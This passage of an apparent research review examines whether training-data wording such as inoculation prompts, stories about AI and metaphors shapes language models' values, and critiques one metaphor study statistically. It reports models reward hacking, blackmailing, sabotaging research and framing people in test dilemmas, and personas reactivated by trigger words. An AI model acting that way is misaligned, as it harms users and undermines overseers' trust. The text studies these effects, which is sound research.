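If a model has learned to misbehave only after certain prompts, similar prompts may bring the behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training models on 90 harmless answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Earlier work had shown that GPT-4.1 can adopt a Hitler persona after such training. Without inoculation, the models said their name was Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the format of the 90 answers.

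The researchers then trained ten models with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In tests without this prompt, seven of the ten called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time. When the prompt was restored, the nine models in which inoculation had worked almost always called themselves Hitler. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back at substantial rates. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never called themselves Hitler and others did so 90% of the time, although only the random choices made during training differed between them.

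*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar problem with an invented word that marked the prompts used for unsafe training examples. Negating the prompt or replacing the word with English synonyms often still produced misaligned behaviour, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), a test prompt brings back more of the suppressed behaviour when the model represents it similarly to the training prompt internally. This fits Li and colleagues' earlier finding that harmful answers become more common as prompts get closer to the training examples.

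Inoculation may also suppress a bad habit without replacing it with a good one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* describes a test in which users make false claims about greatest common divisors. A useful model has to reject the claim and give the right answer, but inoculation rarely taught models to do that.

The most important test for AI companies involves reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and training strengthens the attempts that score well. A model may learn to exploit flaws in the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking, and then become misaligned more broadly. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reduced this broader misalignment by 75% to 90% with a prompt that presented reward hacking as acceptable. But when they rewrote the prompts of finished attempts and fine-tuned a model on the edited attempts,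 misalignment remained, especially in tests where the model acted as an agent.

Dubiński and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the difference. They trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using either its own answers or another model's. When they reused the inoculation prompt at test time, 11.6% of replies were misaligned after training on its own answers, and 21.6% after training on the other model's. In a separate DeepSeek-V3.1 experiment, including written reasoning in the training data cut the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. Reinforcement learning uses a model's own attempts, and Anthropic's runs included reasoning, so both factors may have helped.

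### Stories and documents about AI

Developers can also try to shape a model's behaviour with ordinary prose about how AIs act. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on texts with varying amounts of writing about AI. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models more misaligned, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

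Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested several kinds of training text on Anthropic's models. Their main tests put Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time. After training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, the rate was 15%. When the assistant in the training examples also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate was about 3%.

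The assistant refused to misbehave in both sets of examples, so the explanation, or something that came with it, made the difference. The number of examples probably doesn't explain the difference, because repeating some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts per dataset gave similar results. Training on another dataset, in which users faced the dilemmas and Claude advised them, worked as well as the best dilemma training with a small fraction of the text. It also improved behaviour in a broader audit. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

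Anthropic has also reported that training on documents about a model's intended behaviour before fine-tuning worked better than fine-tuning alone, with 1,250 to 80,000 fine-tuning examples. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly broad gains at OpenAI from rewarding models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training.

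Training on examples close to a test can have a much narrower effect. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on dilemmas like those in their test, it misbehaved less on that test, but its behavior in a separate automated audit did not improve.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, show that the effects of documents can be fragile. They gave models documents about dispatchers who choose ships for trading runs by following a fair-minded charter. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the examples (2%) to favour profit, that share fell to 13%, but the model still discussed and endorsed the charter in conversation about as much as before.

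The documents also did little to make models follow rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. The largest model followed two such rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained on unrelated documents. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Baines and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies may use better methods, but the results are a good reason not to judge training by what a model says about its principles.

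Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found an even larger gap between a model's answers and its behaviour. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws and compatible with good behaviour. Afterwards the model's answers described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But when they then trained it to reward hack through reinforcement learning, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Adding a prompt with much the same message during reinforcement learning prevented the problem.

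Jose and Stastny think that the documents could create a new association but not undo the existing one between reward hacking and bad behaviour. As evidence, they found that documents linking reward hacking to consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results, did make reward-hacking models reason that way. They tested only one model and one set of coding tasks. Still, their result shows that the effect of a message depends heavily on where it appears in training, so a developer can't assume that a reassuring description will have the intended effect.

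### Do these results repeat?

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest replication of the insecure-code experiment. They confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, where training on insecure code raised deception by 23 percentage points and misalignment on their own benchmark by 13. They then trained 12 open-weight models on both insecure and secure code, with two runs of each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were significantly more misaligned after insecure code in both runs. Three other models showed a significant difference in one run, and the remaining seven showed none in either run.

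The count of two in 12 probably makes the effect look less consistent than it is. In each of the three mixed cases, the difference was in the expected direction in both runs, and a significant result in only one of them doesn't show that the runs differed. But the smaller models generally showed little or no effect. Misalignment increased with model size (r = 0.67), mainly because of the models with more than 200 billion parameters. The amount of training also mattered. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task after eight of 40 steps, before any misalignment was detectable.

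The evidence on inoculation prompting from different laboratories is mixed. Working outside Anthropic, Jose and Stastny reproduced the benefit that MacDiarmid and colleagues had found in reinforcement learning, though Jose had also worked on Tan and colleagues' original paper. They note that Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. Support for training on documents is also uneven. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* followed up Tice and colleagues' work, and Jose and Stastny report that its benefits often did not survive further training or carry over to more realistic tests.

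Jose and Stastny's study shows why several training runs are needed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the misalignment scores of reward-hacking models ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 in the five runs without the documents and from 0.37 to 0.55 in the four runs with them. Comparing one run from each group could have shown a gap anywhere from 0.01 to 0.30. By treating each run as one observation, they obtained a p-value of 0.008, the lowest possible with so few runs.

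The choice of test questions also has a large effect. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the 20% rate in the original experiment came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Even with the same questions, changing the format can greatly raise or lower the rate.

| Training data | Model | Standard questions | Format resembling the training data |
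|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | GPT-4o | 20% | 65% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.4% |
| Insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

*Share of misaligned answers, from Dubiński and colleagues. The last column uses code-like formats, except in the bottom row, where the prompt mentions a class.*

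A single word in a prompt can trigger harmful behaviour learned in training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of the replies were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip. These models hadn't become harmful in general, and their behaviour doesn't meet the requirement that a value hold across contexts. But the harm extended beyond recipes, so a safety test that never mentions fish would miss it.

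The people who proposed these ideas have done much of this critical work themselves. Betley and Tan both co-wrote the study that found hidden failures in the teaching control and in inoculation prompting. In the dispute over crime metaphors, by contrast, another team reported the failures and the original authors defended the effect.

### Did the framing change meaning or style?

The framings that worked in these studies changed the meaning of the training examples. The teaching requests changed who was asking for insecure code and why. The inoculation prompts described what behaviour the model should expect, and Kutasov and colleagues' better examples included reasons for behaving well. A change of style, such as making the teacher's request more formal or colourful, would not affect any of this.

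Kutasov and colleagues came closest to testing form when they rewrote documents about Claude's constitution as conversations with nearly the same information. Models trained on the documents recalled the facts better than models trained on the conversations, but the difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. Tan and colleagues found that individual words in an inoculation prompt can matter. Prompts that mentioned malice prevented almost all the misalignment, while prompts that mentioned only evil worked somewhat less well. However, these words differ in meaning as well as style, because "malice" implies an intention to harm more clearly than "evil" does.

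Training data can change a model's behaviour without describing anything harmful. Tan and colleagues trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became somewhat misaligned. Training on popular tastes had no such effect. This is possibly because odd tastes suggest an odd or hostile speaker, and the model learns to answer as that speaker would. If so, a metaphor in training data could also change later behaviour through what it suggests about the person using it.

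If a metaphor in training data changes a model's behaviour through its meaning, a literal sentence with the same meaning might have the same effect. For example, a teacher in the training data might write "My students need vulnerable code to cut their teeth on" instead of "My students need vulnerable code to practise on". Both sentences give the same reason, so if they prevent misalignment equally well, the metaphor adds nothing. But a text that calls hackers predators makes a claim about them that a literal version may leave out, and that claim could cause a difference in later behaviour.

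The fish recipes suggest another way a metaphor could matter. If the bad advice in a training set is full of war metaphors and the good advice is not, a model might learn to misbehave when a question mentions battles or enemies. Any vocabulary that appeared only in the bad examples might have had the same effect, but a researcher who saw this could easily conclude that war metaphors in particular corrupt a model's values.

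## Does the study linking metaphors to misalignment hold up?

Hu and colleagues concluded that metaphors in training data help misalignment spread from one subject to another, but their results support only a narrower claim. Two models became more harmful after extra training on poetry, and one became less harmful when the researchers blanked out words that a program had flagged as metaphors. Their controls can't show that metaphor caused these changes.

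In the main experiments, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned reasoning models on bad advice that looked innocent, usually about medicine. They then tested the models on other subjects, such as computer security and law, and on questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Qwen3-32B, also one of the tested models, graded the replies on a five-level harm scale, and those in the top two levels, "Major" and "Critical", counted as misaligned. The published grading prompt is about a model's reasoning, so the ratings may describe the reasoning more than the final advice.

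### Poetry before harmful training

Hu and colleagues continued pre-training two models on 42,700 poems, which they chose because poems are rich in metaphor, and then fine-tuned the models on bad advice. The comparison models had the same fine-tuning but no poems.

| Model and subject of the bad advice | Test questions | Misaligned without poetry | Misaligned with poetry | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
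| Qwen3-32B, medicine | TruthfulQA | 13.5% | 45.0% | 31.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, medicine | Security | 24.5% | 53.8% | 29.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, medicine | Legal | 23.8% | 60.4% | 36.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, law | TruthfulQA | 34.5% | 49.5% | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, law | Security | 7.0% | 16.4% | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, law | Medical | 24.4% | 33.8% | 9.4 |

The choice of questions is unlikely to explain these gaps, because even the weakest result is 2.5 times its standard error with the stated numbers of questions. But the poetry models also had more training, and poems differ from bad medical advice in many ways besides metaphor. Hu and colleagues needed an equally large corpus of plain prose for comparison, which they didn't have.

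This omission is serious because harmless text can also make a model less safe. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on 14,624 ordinary questions and answers from each of two public datasets. Both models then complied with more harmful requests, whichever dataset was used. When the researchers trained one model on its own answers to the questions instead, its compliance rose far less, so most of the increase seems to come from training on unfamiliar text. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports a similar loss of safety in two models after fine-tuning on maths problems, sentiment labels or code.

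Still, Hu and colleagues measured harmful answers to ordinary questions, not compliance with harmful requests. Some evidence suggests that lost safety training doesn't explain such answers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), versions of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the usual versions after fine-tuning on incorrect answers. Tice and colleagues trained their finished models on another 728 million tokens (words or parts of words) of harmless material, and misalignment stayed roughly the same. Plain prose might therefore have had little effect on Hu and colleagues' models. But neither study put harmless training before harmful fine-tuning, so only the missing control could settle the question.

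Poetry may also have made the models less competent. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, counted an answer as misaligned only if the grader also found it reasonably coherent. Hu and colleagues' scale has no separate rating for coherence, so a confused answer about a drug or a contract could count as harmful.

Hu and colleagues also suggested that poetry affects larger models more. But their two models came from different families and were fine-tuned on different bad advice. Qwen also went through its data 10 times and DeepSeek only twice, so the comparison is weak evidence that size made the difference.

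### Poems without their metaphors

To separate metaphor from the other properties of poetry, Hu and colleagues trained DeepSeek on the same poems with the detected metaphors blanked out. On security questions, 7.0% of answers were misaligned without poetry, about 13% after the masked poems and 16.4% after the full poems. On medical questions, the figures were 24.4%, about 28.5% and 33.8%. The masked poems therefore produced 63% of the full poems' increase on security questions and 44% on medical ones.

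Hu and colleagues concluded that metaphors account for only part of the effect of poetry. If each figure comes from 300 questions, the gap between full and masked poems is only 1.2 standard errors on security questions and 1.4 on medical ones. Even combined, the two results fall just short of significance.

This result might understate the effect of the metaphors, because the detector probably missed many of them, or overstate it, because blanks damage a poem whatever they replace. Randomly masked poems would have shown how much of the difference came from the damage, but Hu and colleagues used random masking only in their later experiments.

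### Masking metaphors in bad advice

The second experiment has a better control. Hu and colleagues took about 19,000 bad medical answers, in which the detector found 49,772 metaphors. They masked the metaphors in one version of the data and the same number of randomly chosen tokens in another. After 20 passes through the data, the Qwen3-32B model trained without the metaphors gave misaligned answers to 28.8% of security questions, compared with 47.1% for the random-mask model. On legal questions, the rates were 19.3% and 28.0%.

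There were 400 questions on each subject. If they are independent, the standard error of the security gap comes from the average of the two rates, p = 0.3795:

- SE = √(p(1 − p) × 2/400) = √(0.3795 × 0.6205 × 0.005) = 0.034
- z = (0.471 − 0.288)/0.034 = 5.3

The same calculation for legal questions gives z = 2.9. Both results would remain significant after a strict correction for seven comparisons. In the other five comparisons, which include TruthfulQA and the smaller models, z is between 0.5 and 1.5, which is within sampling noise.

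Masking may still have had a weaker effect in those five cases. The five small gaps are all in the same direction and together give a z of about 2.2, and Hu and colleagues call the results consistent across models and datasets. But the claim of a substantial reduction rests on one pair of Qwen3-32B models.

The result also appears to rest on one training run per model, since Hu and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. In Fraser and colleagues' most variable case, five runs that differed only in their random seeds had harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82. That range suggests a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points between runs.

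If Hu and colleagues' runs varied as much as Fraser and colleagues' did, the difference between two single runs would have a standard error of about 5.5 points from this variation alone. Including it along with sampling error reduces z from 5.3 to 2.8 on security questions and from 2.9 to 1.4 on legal ones. This is only an illustration, because Fraser and colleagues used smaller models and a different test. It suggests that the security result is fairly robust, but that the legal one could come from chance variation between runs.

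### What did the masks remove?

Hu and colleagues think metaphors connect different subjects. For example, "bypass" originally meant to go around a physical obstacle. If medical advice uses the word metaphorically, they argue, the model may learn a general idea of evading controls and apply it to computer security. If they are right, masking metaphors should weaken the transfer.

Hu and colleagues again used Qwen3-32B to detect metaphors, this time with instructions and 36 examples. They checked it on VUA20, a collection of texts with metaphors already marked. Only 49% of the expressions it flagged were metaphors (its precision), and it found 45% of all the metaphors (its recall). Its reported accuracy was 79%, but a program that never flagged anything would have been about as accurate, because these figures imply that only about a fifth of the test items were metaphors.

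The detector was still more than twice as precise as random flagging, so masking removed metaphors disproportionately. If it worked equally well on medical advice, it masked about 24,000 metaphors, missed about 30,000 and masked about 25,000 expressions that weren't metaphors. Hu and colleagues argue that the missed metaphors make their test conservative, because a better detector would have produced a larger gap. That is reasonable, but the wrongly masked expressions could have made the gap larger or smaller.

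A bigger problem is that random masks probably remove less meaning than metaphor masks. In the invented sentence "Push through the pain and double the dose", a metaphor mask would remove "Push through", and with it half of the advice. A random mask of the same length might remove "the" and "and", and the model could still learn all of the advice. Matching the number of masked tokens therefore doesn't control for the information lost. A fairer control would mask literal words that are equally hard to guess from the rest of the sentence.

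Hu and colleagues also tested a Qwen3-32B model at several points during fine-tuning on bad medical advice. It gave misaligned answers to 2.27% of security questions after one pass through the data, 11.4% after five, 24.5% after 10 and 47.1% after 20. By interpolation, it would have reached 28.8%, the rate with metaphors masked, after about 12 passes. Masking the metaphors therefore had roughly the same effect as stopping training eight passes early, as one would expect if the masked data simply taught the bad advice more slowly.

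Training the model further could test this, and so could asking it medical questions. If masking metaphors removes the lesson itself, the model should also give less harmful medical advice. If metaphors instead help the lesson spread from medicine to other subjects, the model should stay just as harmful on medicine and improve only on those other subjects. The published masking comparisons all use questions from outside medicine, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations.

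Other ways of choosing what to remove also beat random removal. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (2026) reports that removing the training examples closest to toxic features inside the model cut misalignment by 34.5%, far more than removing random examples did. Hu and colleagues' masking cut it by 39% on security questions and 31% on legal ones. Beating a random control shows that the chosen text mattered, but not which of its properties mattered. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) tested a specific property, varying the preferences to confirm that their unpopularity caused the misalignment.

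Bad advice may spread between subjects without metaphors. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misalignment depended more on the kind of task than on the subject. Models that had learned to be bad tutors were substantially more misaligned on tutoring prompts, whatever the subject, than models that had learned to give bad critiques. Li and colleagues likewise found that the same content caused much more misalignment when the training data looked like requests for advice than when it looked like code to complete. Hu and colleagues' medical, legal and security datasets all consist of advice, which alone could explain the transfer.

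### Why does 47.1% appear twice?

The random-mask model had a rate of 47.1% on security questions. The test of training length gives the same rate after 20 passes, but Hu and colleagues don't mention masking in that test. Its rate after 10 passes, 24.5%, matches that of the model in the poetry experiment that had neither poems nor masks.

Perhaps random masking made no difference and the two models happened to score the same. With equal true rates and 400 independent answers each, two models would match exactly about 3% of the time, or somewhat more often if the same questions are difficult for both. Or both figures may come from one model. If that model had random masks, the test of training length combines masked and unmasked models. If it had no masks, the main comparison lacks its random-mask control, and the 18-point gap could be due to masking anything at all. The paper doesn't explain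 the match, so Hu and colleagues would need to publish the individual results to settle which explanation is right.

Some percentages also don't fit the stated numbers of questions. For example, 47.1% of 400 would be 188.4 answers, and 13.5% of the 500 TruthfulQA questions would be 67.5. Unusable answers or a different number of questions could explain this, and the largest gaps would remain in either case. Without the counts, the z-scores are approximate.

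### The human labels support the result

Hu and colleagues also checked the grader by labelling some of the reasoning themselves, and their labels strengthen the masking result. Their tables cover 100 samples from each model.

| Misaligned samples out of 100 | Random mask | Metaphor mask | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| According to the researchers | 66 | 37 | 29 |
| According to the model grader | 54 | 42 | 12 |

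Hu and colleagues point out that the grader wrongly called 11.1% of acceptable samples misaligned under metaphor masking, compared with 2.9% under random masking. The grader also missed 13 of the 66 misaligned samples from the random-mask model but only 2 of the 37 from the metaphor-mask model. Both errors work against their hypothesis, because they made the gap between the models look smaller on these samples than it was in the human labels. The gap has a z of 4.1 in the human labels and 1.7 in the grader's.

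This is the study's strongest evidence that masking reduced harm, but it has two weaknesses. Hu and colleagues don't say whether they knew which model had produced each sample. The samples also may not be representative, because the grader labeled 54% and 42% of them misaligned, a higher share than in the full set of security or legal answers for the same condition. And better labels can't solve the problem of what the masks removed.

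### Corrective examples and swapped metaphors

Hu and colleagues then tried to repair a misaligned Qwen3-32B model with 10, 50 or 100 examples of good medical advice. With 10 examples, 25% of its answers were still Critical when the metaphors were masked, compared with 17% after random masking. With 50 examples the rates were 16% and 14%, and with 100 they were 10% and 9%. If each rate comes from about 200 answers, the gap at 10 examples is borderline (z of about 2.0) and the other two are well within chance. Hu and colleagues counted only Critical answers here, although they had also counted Major ones as misaligned in the earlier experiments.

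They take this as a sign that metaphors help good behaviour spread as well as bad. But if masking metaphors removes more meaning, it should weaken any lesson, good or bad, so the result fits the rival explanation equally well. Small corrective datasets can also mislead in other ways. In Rao and colleagues' study, a misaligned model seemed to recover after only 40 examples of good financial advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared.

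In another test, Hu and colleagues put good advice in the prompt and changed one metaphor in it. When they replaced "fitness is a journey, not a two-week sprint" with a comparison between a Pacific voyage and a harbour cruise, the share of Critical answers rose from 20% to 40%. In another example, they changed the body's "warning system" to a "dashboard check engine light", and the share fell from 40% to 20%.

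Hu and colleagues relied on their own judgment that the Pacific voyage suggests danger and that the engine light is more concrete than the warning system, without running a norming study to check. A reader could just as well take the voyage to mean patience. The two original examples produced rates of 20% and 40% before anyone changed a metaphor, so choosing a different piece of good advice changed the rate as much as swapping metaphors did. The paper doesn't give the number of questions, and a gap between 20% and 40% needs about 40 questions per version to reach significance.

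Letting a model reason before it answers cut Critical answers from 36.7% to 13.3%, and the study also links this benefit to metaphors. Hu and colleagues changed no metaphors in that comparison, so it provides no evidence for the link.

### Features inside the model

Hu and colleagues looked for a mechanism using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features that people can try to label. They compared the features before and after harmful fine-tuning, following the method of *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Some features, including one they labelled "evasion of detection or controls", were active in harmful answers across subjects, while others were active only in harmful medical answers.

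Activity in the features shared across subjects rose less after metaphor masking than after random masking. Activity in the medical features rose about as much or more, which suggests that the model still learned much of the medical lesson. This is the best evidence for the bridge explanation, but it is indirect because it concerns internal activity rather than the quality of medical answers. It also comes from a handful of features in models with no reported repeat runs.

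Increasing the "evasion" feature made the original model's answers more harmful, but reducing it didn't significantly improve the misaligned models. So the feature can contribute to harm, but it doesn't control the misalignment by itself. Hu and colleagues also report no comparison with a random change of the same size, which could disrupt a model too. Drake and Eberstadt made this comparison in Qwen2.5 models in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026). Adding a direction taken from a misaligned model produced 2.83% misaligned answers, while random directions produced about 1.1%. The specific direction had an effect, but a researcher without the control would have overstated it.

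Hu and colleagues also built a detector that uses these features to predict whether an answer will be misaligned before the model writes it. On 100 balanced test questions, where guessing would get 50% right, it was 75% accurate with 10 features and 80% with 50. That may be useful, but it isn't evidence about metaphor, because some questions are riskier than others and the detector could be picking up on that. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted alignment scores after harmful fine-tuning from how the model represented the questions beforehand.

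### The narrower claim

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a reply to the study, and no other team appears to have tried to repeat it. Its data support the claim that, in one pair of Qwen3-32B models, masking words that a detector flagged as metaphors reduced harmful answers about security, and probably about law, more than masking random tokens did. They also support the claim that two models became more harmful when trained on poems before bad advice than when trained on the bad advice alone. Both findings are worth following up. Hu and colleagues published the human labels, which makes the first finding more credible, and the masked-poetry result, which makes the second easier to judge.

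Even a successful replication would provide little evidence about frames like "crime is a beast". Under the detector's instructions, "overwhelming" counts as a metaphor in a sentence about managing diabetes, as does "valuable" in one about teachers' work. These are ordinary English words that don't frame an issue in a way that favours one policy over another. Hu and colleagues took their definition of metaphor partly from Steen's work on identifying metaphors in text, yet they cite the 2011 result for the "powerful influence" of a single word without mentioning that Steen later failed to find this effect.

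## What should a study show before its claim is accepted?

A study should show evidence for every part of its claim, and the claim that wording changes a model's values has several parts. The standards below are a proposal, not an official rule, based on what went wrong and what went right in the studies of people and of models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments until the end of March 2026 on a draft guide to automated tests of language models. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST wrote that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

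### Matching the evidence to the claim

| Claim | Evidence needed, in addition to the rows above |
|---|---|
| This text moves this answer | Repeated answers to two versions of one text, with a gap too large for chance |
| This kind of wording moves this kind of judgment | Many pairs of texts on different issues, and a larger shift than literal paraphrases produce |
| The change reaches values | The same shift in trade-offs, other tasks and actions, while beliefs about the facts stay the same |
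| The change lasts through training | A difference between models trained on the two wordings, in prompts that use neither, across several training runs and after further training |

A study that shows one text changes one answer establishes cause and effect for that text, and sometimes that is enough. For example, a company that puts the same instructions before every conversation needs to know only what happens if it rewords those instructions.

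A claim about a kind of wording, such as war metaphors, is also a prediction about texts nobody has tested. One pair of texts can't support it, however small the p-value. For the same reason, a claim about "language models" needs results from several models by different developers.

If the claim is about values, the study also has to rule out simpler explanations for a changed answer, such as a new belief about who commits the crimes. If the claim is that the change lasts, the study has to show that the difference remains once the wording is gone, which requires a training study. If that study measures only the rate of harmful answers, it should report a lasting change in behaviour. A study has to meet all four requirements to support the claim that wording has lastingly changed what a model values.

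### Why sample texts as well as answers?

When an analysis ignores the differences between stimuli, its result applies to new participants only if they see exactly the same stimuli. A significant result may then fail to replicate with a different but comparable set. Psychologists have argued about this for half a century. Wolsiefer, Westfall and Judd, who study tests of implicit attitudes, trace the point to a 1973 paper by Herbert Clark.

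Wells and Windschitl (1999) recommended using several instances of a category whenever the instances might differ, a practice they called stimulus sampling. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, showed that ignoring this variation can substantially bias an analysis. They proposed mixed models, which treat both participants and stimuli as samples from larger groups. Yarkoni (2022), in *The generalizability crisis*, extended the argument to tasks and research sites, and blamed many of psychology's sweeping conclusions on researchers claiming more than their statistics cover.

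The temptation is greater with language models, because another thousand answers cost almost nothing while another good pair of texts takes work. Suppose a researcher writes m pairs of texts and collects n answers to each wording. The true shift differs from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of τ, and a single answer has a variance of σ². The measured shift for one pair then has a variance of τ² + 2σ²/n, because each of the two wordings adds σ²/n of sampling error. Averaging over m independent pairs divides this by m:

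Variance of the average shift = τ²/m + 2σ²/(mn)

Collecting more answers reduces only the second term, while writing more pairs reduces both. In the next table, τ is 0.10, or 10 percentage points, and σ² is 0.25, the variance of a yes-or-no answer when half the answers are "yes".

| Text pairs | Answers per wording | Total answers | Margin if texts are ignored | Margin with texts included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
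| 1 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 1.4 | 19.6 |
| 10 | 300 | 6,000 | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| 60 | 50 | 6,000 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 300 | 10 | 6,000 | 2.5 | 2.8 |

*Margins are half the width of a 95% interval, in percentage points.*

With one pair and 20,000 answers, the researcher would probably report a margin of 1.4 points. That margin is correct for those two texts, but the margin for that kind of wording in general is about 20 points. The researcher couldn't detect the problem from the data, because a single pair contains no information about τ, the variation in the effect between pairs. Sixty pairs give a margin of 3.6 points with less than a third as many answers.

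The value of 10 points for τ is only an illustration, but it isn't extreme. In the meta-analysis of metaphor experiments on people, the true effects had a standard deviation equivalent to roughly 7 to 9 points on an evenly split question, though this also includes differences between whole studies. The formula assumes that the texts resemble a random sample. Nobody has a list of all war metaphors to sample from, so a researcher should at least report who wrote the texts, what instructions the writers received, and which texts were discarded.

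Repeating a question can add little information. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) describes an experiment with 36 programming tasks, each repeated 13 times. For some models and outcomes, the repeats were so alike that all 13 carried little more information than one. Kaplan (2026) makes the same point about the insecure-code experiment in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. The 20% misalignment rate that Betley and colleagues found there rests on only eight independent questions, however many replies they collected.

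Official guidance on model evaluations now includes this distinction. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population, according to NIST's announcement, *New Report* (2026). Keller and colleagues recommend that evaluators say which one they are estimating, and they demonstrate mixed-effects models on results from 22 leading language models.

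Extra answers still help up to a point. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an example by Miller, of Anthropic, in which collecting more responses cut the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%. But the analysis has to account for how the answers are grouped. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing models, warns that treating repeated samples as independent makes the standard error too small.

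When a study compares one kind of metaphor with one control, the analysis can be simple. The researcher averages the answers to each wording, subtracts one average from the other, and treats the 60 differences as 60 observations. Studies with many models or unequal groups need a more elaborate method, such as the random-effects model that Mandujano Reyes (2026) describes in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*.

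### A design for a prompt study

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether war metaphors make models favour punishment. The researcher could choose 60 local problems that no published framing experiment has used, such as fare-dodging, illegal dumping and cheating in driving tests. The beast and virus report would be a poor choice of text because models have probably been trained on discussions of it.

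Writers who don't know the hypothesis then describe each problem three times, once with a war metaphor and twice in literal language. The metaphorical version might begin "Fare-dodgers have declared war on the city's buses". The literal versions might begin "More and more passengers openly refuse to pay on the city's buses" and "On the city's buses, open refusal to pay is increasingly common".

The second literal version checks the method. Neither paraphrase contains the metaphor, so the average difference between them should be close to zero if the first is chosen at random. The spread of the differences shows how much any rewording moves an answer. Kaplan ran a similar check by sampling the same model twice under each of 40 conditions. On questions about self-interest, the two samples differed significantly in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

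Hu and colleagues avoided literal paraphrases in their training data because a paraphrase can change the meaning or tone, and because readers can interpret a metaphor in several ways. Both concerns are reasonable, but masking words also changes the meaning. Thibodeau and Boroditsky also argued against treating "problem" as a neutral control in descriptions of crime. Raters scored how common each description was on a 100-point scale, giving "problem" 88, "virus" 40 and "beast" 33. A researcher can reduce such differences by choosing metaphors about as familiar as their literal counterparts, and can then measure any that remain.

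A study should show that its metaphorical and literal versions were closely matched before it tested any model on them. In a norming study, people who don't know the hypothesis rate every version for severity, familiarity and what it implies about the cause of the problem. The researcher then drops or rewrites the pairs that differ too much. If the war version leads readers to infer that fare-dodgers are violent, the literal version should also say that they are. Otherwise, the study will test that information along with the metaphor.

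Raters who have not yet been told about the metaphors should also judge the possible answers, because the dispute over neighbourhood watches shows how much can depend on one ambiguous option. Thibodeau and Boroditsky recommend collecting these ratings from the same sample as the experiment, since opinions change. In one of their experiments, people were more likely to choose options at the beginning or end of the list, so studies of models should also randomise the order.

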